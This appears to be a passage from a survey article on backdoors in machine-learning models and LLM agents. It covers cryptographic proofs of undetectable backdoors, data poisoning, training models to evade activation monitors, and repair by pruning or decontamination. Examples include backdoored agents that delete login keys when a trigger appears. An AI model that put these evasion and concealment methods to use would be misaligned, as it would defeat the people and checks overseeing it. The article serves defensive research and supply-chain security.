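A better second test can't go wrong for the same reasons as the first. If an inspection of the weights flags a model, the inspector could search for a trigger and run the model on it. A string that makes a coding agent issue the same unrequested command in many unrelated tasks is hard to explain without a backdoor. The evidence is weaker if the string only makes the model comply with harmful requests, since Hughes and colleagues found that searches also turn up ordinary jailbreaks.

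### What a clean result rules out

In the same repository, 9 of the 90,239 checkpoints that pass the detector are backdoored, about 1 in 10,000. Backdoors are rare there, so the chance was already only 1 in 1,000 before the test, and a clean result reduces it about tenfold.

The tenfold reduction applies only to the family of edits that Zeng and colleagues tested. If a model with a backdoor learned in training is no more likely to be flagged than a clean model, a clean result doesn't change the odds that the model has such a backdoor. A scan of the weights also doesn't cover the rest of the download. Microsoft points out that an attacker can put ordinary malware in a model's files that runs when the model is loaded. Conventional malware scanners look for this.

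A better detector might catch the backdoors that today's detectors miss, but cryptographers have proved that for some backdoors no better detector can exist.

### Proofs of undetectability

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) considered a customer who pays an untrusted company to train a classifier, such as a bank that wants a model to approve or reject loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing it very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount. This is broader than a fixed trigger because the key works on every input.

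They call the backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell a model from the dishonest training procedure apart from one trained honestly. In the terms used for detectors,

|detection rate − false alarm rate| ≤ ε

for every detector that runs in a reasonable time, where ε is negligibly small. Such a detector would have an AUROC of about 50%.

They proved two main results, which differ in what the inspector can see:

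- **Access to outputs.** Any classifier can have a backdoor that no efficient inspector can find by querying the model, provided that secure digital signatures exist. Even with query access to the original as well, the inspector cannot find a single input on which the two differ. The proof gives no protection against an inspector who reads the weights.
- **Access to weights.** Some backdoors remain undetectable even if the inspector has all the weights and the training data. This proof covers only two simple kinds of model, those trained on random Fourier features (a fixed random transformation of the input) and random networks with one hidden layer. It assumes that certain problems are too hard for any efficient algorithm. For the first kind these are lattice problems, on which much of modern cryptography relies, and for the second the problem of finding a planted group of interconnected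 points in a random network.

The proof for outputs is more general, and it means that no amount of behavioural testing can certify an untrusted classifier. The proof for weights left open whether a similar result was possible for realistic networks. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extended it to larger networks, including language models, but only if they contain obfuscated programs, which scramble how a computation works without changing its result. Models without a backdoor would have to contain such programs too, and the technique is far from practical.

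Two papers from 2026 study networks closer to ordinary ones. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) covers pre-trained image classifiers, including convolutional networks and vision transformers. It proves that no efficient detector with access to the weights can reliably tell the backdoored model from a clean copy with random noise added. The proof assumes the hardness of Sparse PCA, the problem of deciding whether random data vary slightly more than expected in one hidden direction that involves only a few coordinates.

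The theorem compares a backdoored model with a noisy copy of the original, which is an important restriction. A defender who has the original can see that the weights have changed and could reject every altered copy. Choudhary and colleagues argue that a sound detector must accept the noisy copy, because under a mild condition it makes the same predictions as the original. But their backdoored models were between 1.5 and 8.5 percentage points less accurate than the originals. If the noisy copies lost no accuracy, an accuracy test would sometimes separate the two, and if they lost as much, they did not make the same predictions as the originals. This is consistent with the theorem, which shows only that a detector's advantage shrinks towards zero as the layers become wider and gives no value for any particular network. In the paper's experiments, three existing detectors had an average advantage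 of 0.12, where 0 is equivalent to guessing.

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, prove a stronger form of undetectability, which holds against detectors with unlimited computing power. It covers deep networks that meet three conditions:

- The first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses n input numbers into m.
- The remaining layers neither stretch nor shrink distances by more than a limited factor.
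- The inputs are whole numbers in a limited range, as in a digital image.

For any efficient way of training such a network, there is a dishonest version for which

detection rate − false alarm rate ≤ ε, with ε of the order of √(m/n)

If we ignore logarithmic factors, compressing 10,000 inputs to 100 gives an ε of about 0.1. No detector with a 5% false-alarm rate could then catch more than about 15% of the backdoored networks.

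This backdoor does not make a model carry out a command. It lets the key's owner change any input substantially while the network's output stays almost the same, which could help to get a forbidden image past a filter. Bogdanov and colleagues measure its strength by how much closer the key's owner can bring two outputs than an efficient outsider can. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, the strength is at least of the order of

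2^(n/m) / (β √(nm))

where β measures how far the later layers can distort distances. For the same 10,000 inputs, this is about 10²⁷ divided by β. By contrast, in one of the two constructions that Goldwasser and colleagues gave for inspectors with access to the weights, an outsider could do better than the key's owner.

| Proof | What the inspector sees | Models | Assumption behind undetectability | What the attacker controls |
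|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues | Outputs | Any classifier | Secure digital signatures | The finished model |
| Goldwasser and colleagues | Weights and training data | Two simple kinds of random network | Hard lattice or planted-group problems | Random numbers used in training |
| Choudhary and colleagues | Weights | Pre-trained image classifiers, compared with noisy copies | Hardness of Sparse PCA | The weights |
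| Bogdanov and colleagues | Weights | Deep networks that meet three conditions | None | Random numbers for the first layer |

The four proofs rule out a general method for certifying any model from an untrusted supplier as free of backdoors. They also limit trigger search because, as Khilar points out, an inspector who recovers a working trigger has detected the backdoor. None of the proofs shows that someone can hide a backdoor in the weights of an ordinary language model.

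### Backdoors learned from poisoned data

In all of these proofs, the attacker controls the training procedure or the finished weights. Many of the backdoors discussed so far came from poisoned examples instead. Goldwasser and colleagues thought such backdoors would probably be detectable, because statistical tests had already found traces of poisoning.

In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) proves a related claim about the verifier, V, the rule that decides whether an input is a trigger. An attacker with a complicated rule can keep inventing new triggers as the defender blocks old ones. Kaneko asks whether the rule could be like a cryptographic key, easy for the attacker to use but impossible for the defender to work out.

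If the rule enters training only through the labels of the poisoned examples, the answer is no. Let S be the labelled examples, Train(S) the model they produce, and B a test that returns 1 if the backdoor activates. Then

h(x) = B(Train(S), x)

predicts whether any input x is a trigger, and it is wrong no more often than the backdoor itself misfires. Installing the backdoor has therefore amounted to learning the rule. A defender with as many labelled examples could repeat the attacker's training and obtain an equally good copy of the rule. Conversely, if a rule is too hard for any efficient procedure to learn from examples, no attacker can install it by poisoning.

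Kaneko tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using sequences of 16 numbers. In one version, an input was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. After training on 10,000 triggers, the attacker's backdoored models distinguished new triggers from other inputs with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models with 85% to 93%. In the other version, each number was multiplied by its own secret coefficient, the results were added, and whether the input was a trigger depended on the remainder after dividing the total by 1,024. Both sides' models then scored about 50%, no better than guessing. The attacker's models had largely memorised their training examples without learning the rule.

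The theorem doesn't make a clean scan more trustworthy, because it concerns reconstructing the rule, which Kaneko explicitly distinguishes from detecting a backdoor. The theorem also assumes the defender has labelled examples of triggers, which someone inspecting a newly downloaded model lacks. One experiment replaced these with inputs proposed by a trigger search and labelled using the backdoored model's responses. This worked as well as having the true labels when the trigger consisted of one or two strings, but when ten strings all had to be present, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples. Both the search and the labelling relied on the defender knowing the payload, so access to the model alone would not have been enough.

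The result is more useful after an attack. If an organisation has logs of runs in which the backdoor activated, it can try to learn the rule that activates it and block future triggers. It might not need many logs, since Yang and colleagues installed a backdoor in their shopping agent with 50 poisoned examples.

Kaneko's theorem does not apply when the attacker writes the weights directly, manipulates the randomness of training or optimises the poisoned inputs themselves. Kaneko cites a transformer backdoor written directly into the weights and designed so that nobody without the key can find a working trigger, even with full access to the weights. Such a backdoor would defeat trigger search, although the altered weights might still look unusual.

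Attackers can make a clean result less informative without using cryptography. If they know how an activation monitor works, they can train a model to evade it, though this sometimes weakens the model's other abilities. Evasion may still leave evidence. When Khilar penalised the weight changes that his method looks for, the method no longer returned the trigger as its answer, but in all eight models the trigger still ranked first in at least one of the places scanned. A defender could therefore examine several candidates for each model, but this would produce more false alarms.

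### Rejecting or repairing a flagged model

The simplest response to a flag is to use another model. A user who can download the official release loses little by rejecting a suspicious copy, even if the flag is probably wrong. A repository that removed every flagged model would lose nearly a tenth of its clean ones. It would also need stronger evidence than a flag before accusing a publisher.

A defender can repair a flagged model when it is valuable and there is no clean replacement, but ordinary fine-tuning is a poor way to do it. Khilar trained 17 backdoored models on one pass through clean data, and the backdoors still worked 99% of the time. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that their backdoor based on digital signatures can survive further training. In Choudhary and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning weakened the backdoors in some models but not reliably.

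If the inspector knows part of the trigger, repair may be unnecessary. In six of Khilar's models, deleting the recovered token from every prompt reduced the attack's success rate from 100% to an average of 5%. Editing the weights to stop them responding to the token reduced it to 10%. But the filter has to run wherever the model does, and deleting a word such as "ledger" would cause problems for an agent that does bookkeeping.

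In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) studied a repair that doesn't require knowing the trigger. The defender installs a second, known backdoor in the suspect model and then trains the model to ignore it, in the hope that the unknown backdoor disappears too. They tried this on Qwen3-8B agents that used office, banking and everyday tools. One backdoor made the agent delete a folder of login keys if its instructions gave the user's location as Reykjavik.

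Installing the second backdoor was enough to erase about 56% of the original ones. Of the rest, 15 still worked, ten partly survived, and 19 changed their effect, with the old trigger now producing the new backdoor's action. (These 44 cases match the reported percentage only if it refers to 100 experiments, but the paper gives a total of 115.) A defender who stopped after this step could leave the attacker with a working trigger for a different harmful action.

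Training the model to ignore the second backdoor removed most of what was left. Huang and colleagues tried two versions of this training:

| What the model learns to do when it sees the known trigger | Original backdoor works less than 5% of the time |
|---|---|
| Complete the user's task without mentioning the trigger | 21 of 22 cases |
| Point out the trigger, refuse the harmful action and continue the task | 14 of 18 cases |

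The first version reduced the agents' success on ordinary tasks by about four percentage points. Backdoors were harder to remove when a model had several. When a model had two to four, installing another erased only 36% of the existing ones. Even when the defender knew one of the original triggers and trained the model to ignore it, another backdoor still worked at least 5% of the time in 8 of 60 measurements.

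Pruning aims at a smaller part of the model. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, removed backdoors that made chat models comply with harmful requests. Their method works as follows:

1. Search for a short string that makes the model respond to harmful requests as it does to harmless ones.
2. Compare each neuron's average activation on harmful requests that include the string with its average on ordinary prompts and on harmful requests without it.
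3. Greatly weaken the neurons whose activations differ most, about 0.1% of the total.

Repairing the models cut the average success rate of the original triggers from 65.2% to 2.5% across five models and four attacks, though about one attack in ten still succeeded on Llama 2. Safety fine-tuning, the best of the seven alternatives, left the average at 22.6%, although it did about as well as the repair on some models. The repaired models kept about 97% of their performance on ordinary tasks.

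The strings from step 1 were mostly gibberish and unrelated to the real triggers, and they may have been ordinary jailbreaks. The repair still worked on the real triggers, probably because both kinds of input suppress refusals. The repair may not work on a coding agent whose backdoor inserts a vulnerability, since such a backdoor need not suppress any refusal.

### Triggers that the model still recognises

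A repaired model can still recognise the trigger after it has stopped carrying out the harmful action. Huang and colleagues could measure this because they had trained each backdoored agent to announce the trigger with a phrase such as "Magic location detected!" before acting. In the three models they checked after the second version of the training, the agents still announced the known trigger every time but almost never carried out its action. The agents had learned to do this, so the result shows that a model can recognise a trigger without acting on it, but not that every repaired model will still recognise its trigger.

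Activations suggest that a model can also keep recognising a trigger when nobody trains it to. One agent again behaved normally on the original trigger, but words related to the trigger still appeared among the strongest predictions in its intermediate layers. After Li, Han and colleagues' pruning, harmful requests with the trigger took a different path through the middle layers from harmful requests without it. The activations for requests with the trigger came to resemble those that lead to a refusal only in the last layers.

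An activation monitor may therefore still flag a model that no longer does what the attacker wanted. But the model's remaining recognition of the trigger may also be a risk. Huang and colleagues found that further training can attach an old trigger to a new action, so a defender cannot assume that a repaired model will stay safe after its next round of fine-tuning.

It is also hard to confirm that a repair has worked. These researchers could measure success because they knew the original triggers. A defender who doesn't know the trigger cannot run the same test, and a clean result from another scan has the limitations already described.

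### Limiting what an agent can do

Permissions limit the harm from a backdoor whether or not anyone has detected it. Zeng and colleagues note that a payload of a few tokens can fetch and run a much longer program. The damage therefore depends on what the agent can access, and hardly at all on how many neurons the attacker edited. Matsuoka similarly notes that a model on a computer with no network connection cannot send data to anyone, even if its weights contain an instruction to do so.

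Matsuoka also considers instructions that reach a clean model after its release, which a scan of the checkpoint would miss. Such an instruction could stay inactive in the agent's memory or an add-on until an ordinary email activated it months later. If the agent's credentials also allow it to change backups, the organisation may be unable to recover from the attack. As of August 2026, Matsuoka had found no public record of an attack that combined all these steps, although researchers had demonstrated each separately. The most reliable protections in his analysis include access controls the agent cannot change and backups it cannot reach.

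In recommendations published by Microsoft in November 2026, Zeng and colleagues combine such limits with inspection. They advise repositories and vendors to have AI agents audit every model's weights, to compare each model with its declared base model, and to test agent systems with deliberately backdoored models. They also recommend showing users a model's origin and audit status before they download it, with a warning that passing an audit does not guarantee safety.

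Organisations that run agents should ask vendors for the declared base model, a list of changes and the audit results. They should give an agent access to passwords, sensitive files and production systems only when it needs them, and log its commands, file changes and network connections. A person should approve consequential actions before the agent takes them. Microsoft likewise recommends its scanner for memorised triggers only as one part of a wider defence.

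If the publisher correctly names the base model, the inspector can use it as a clean reference. Zeng and colleagues expect the comparison to reveal a backdoor as a large change to a few neurons. Their own attack produces such a change, but most backdoors learned from poisoned data do not.

Digital signatures can make the declaration more reliable. A publisher can sign a record of where a model came from, which earlier version it is based on and how it was fine-tuned. Anyone who downloads the model can then check who signed it and whether the files have changed since. These checks would reveal an attacker's edits to the weights after signing, provided that the user runs them on receipt and again later, in case someone alters the files on the user's own machines.

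A signature does not show that a model is safe. An employee could edit the weights before the company signs them, or the company could unknowingly train on poisoned data and sign the result. To rule out a dishonest training procedure, the supplier would have to prove that it had carried out the agreed training correctly. The proof would also have to cover the random numbers used in training, since two of the undetectable backdoors described above are planted through those numbers alone. Goldwasser and colleagues consider such a proof possible in principle when a customer only rents computing power for a standard procedure. They leave open how to provide one when the customer also relies on the supplier's expertise to design the training, as anyone who downloads a finished language model does.
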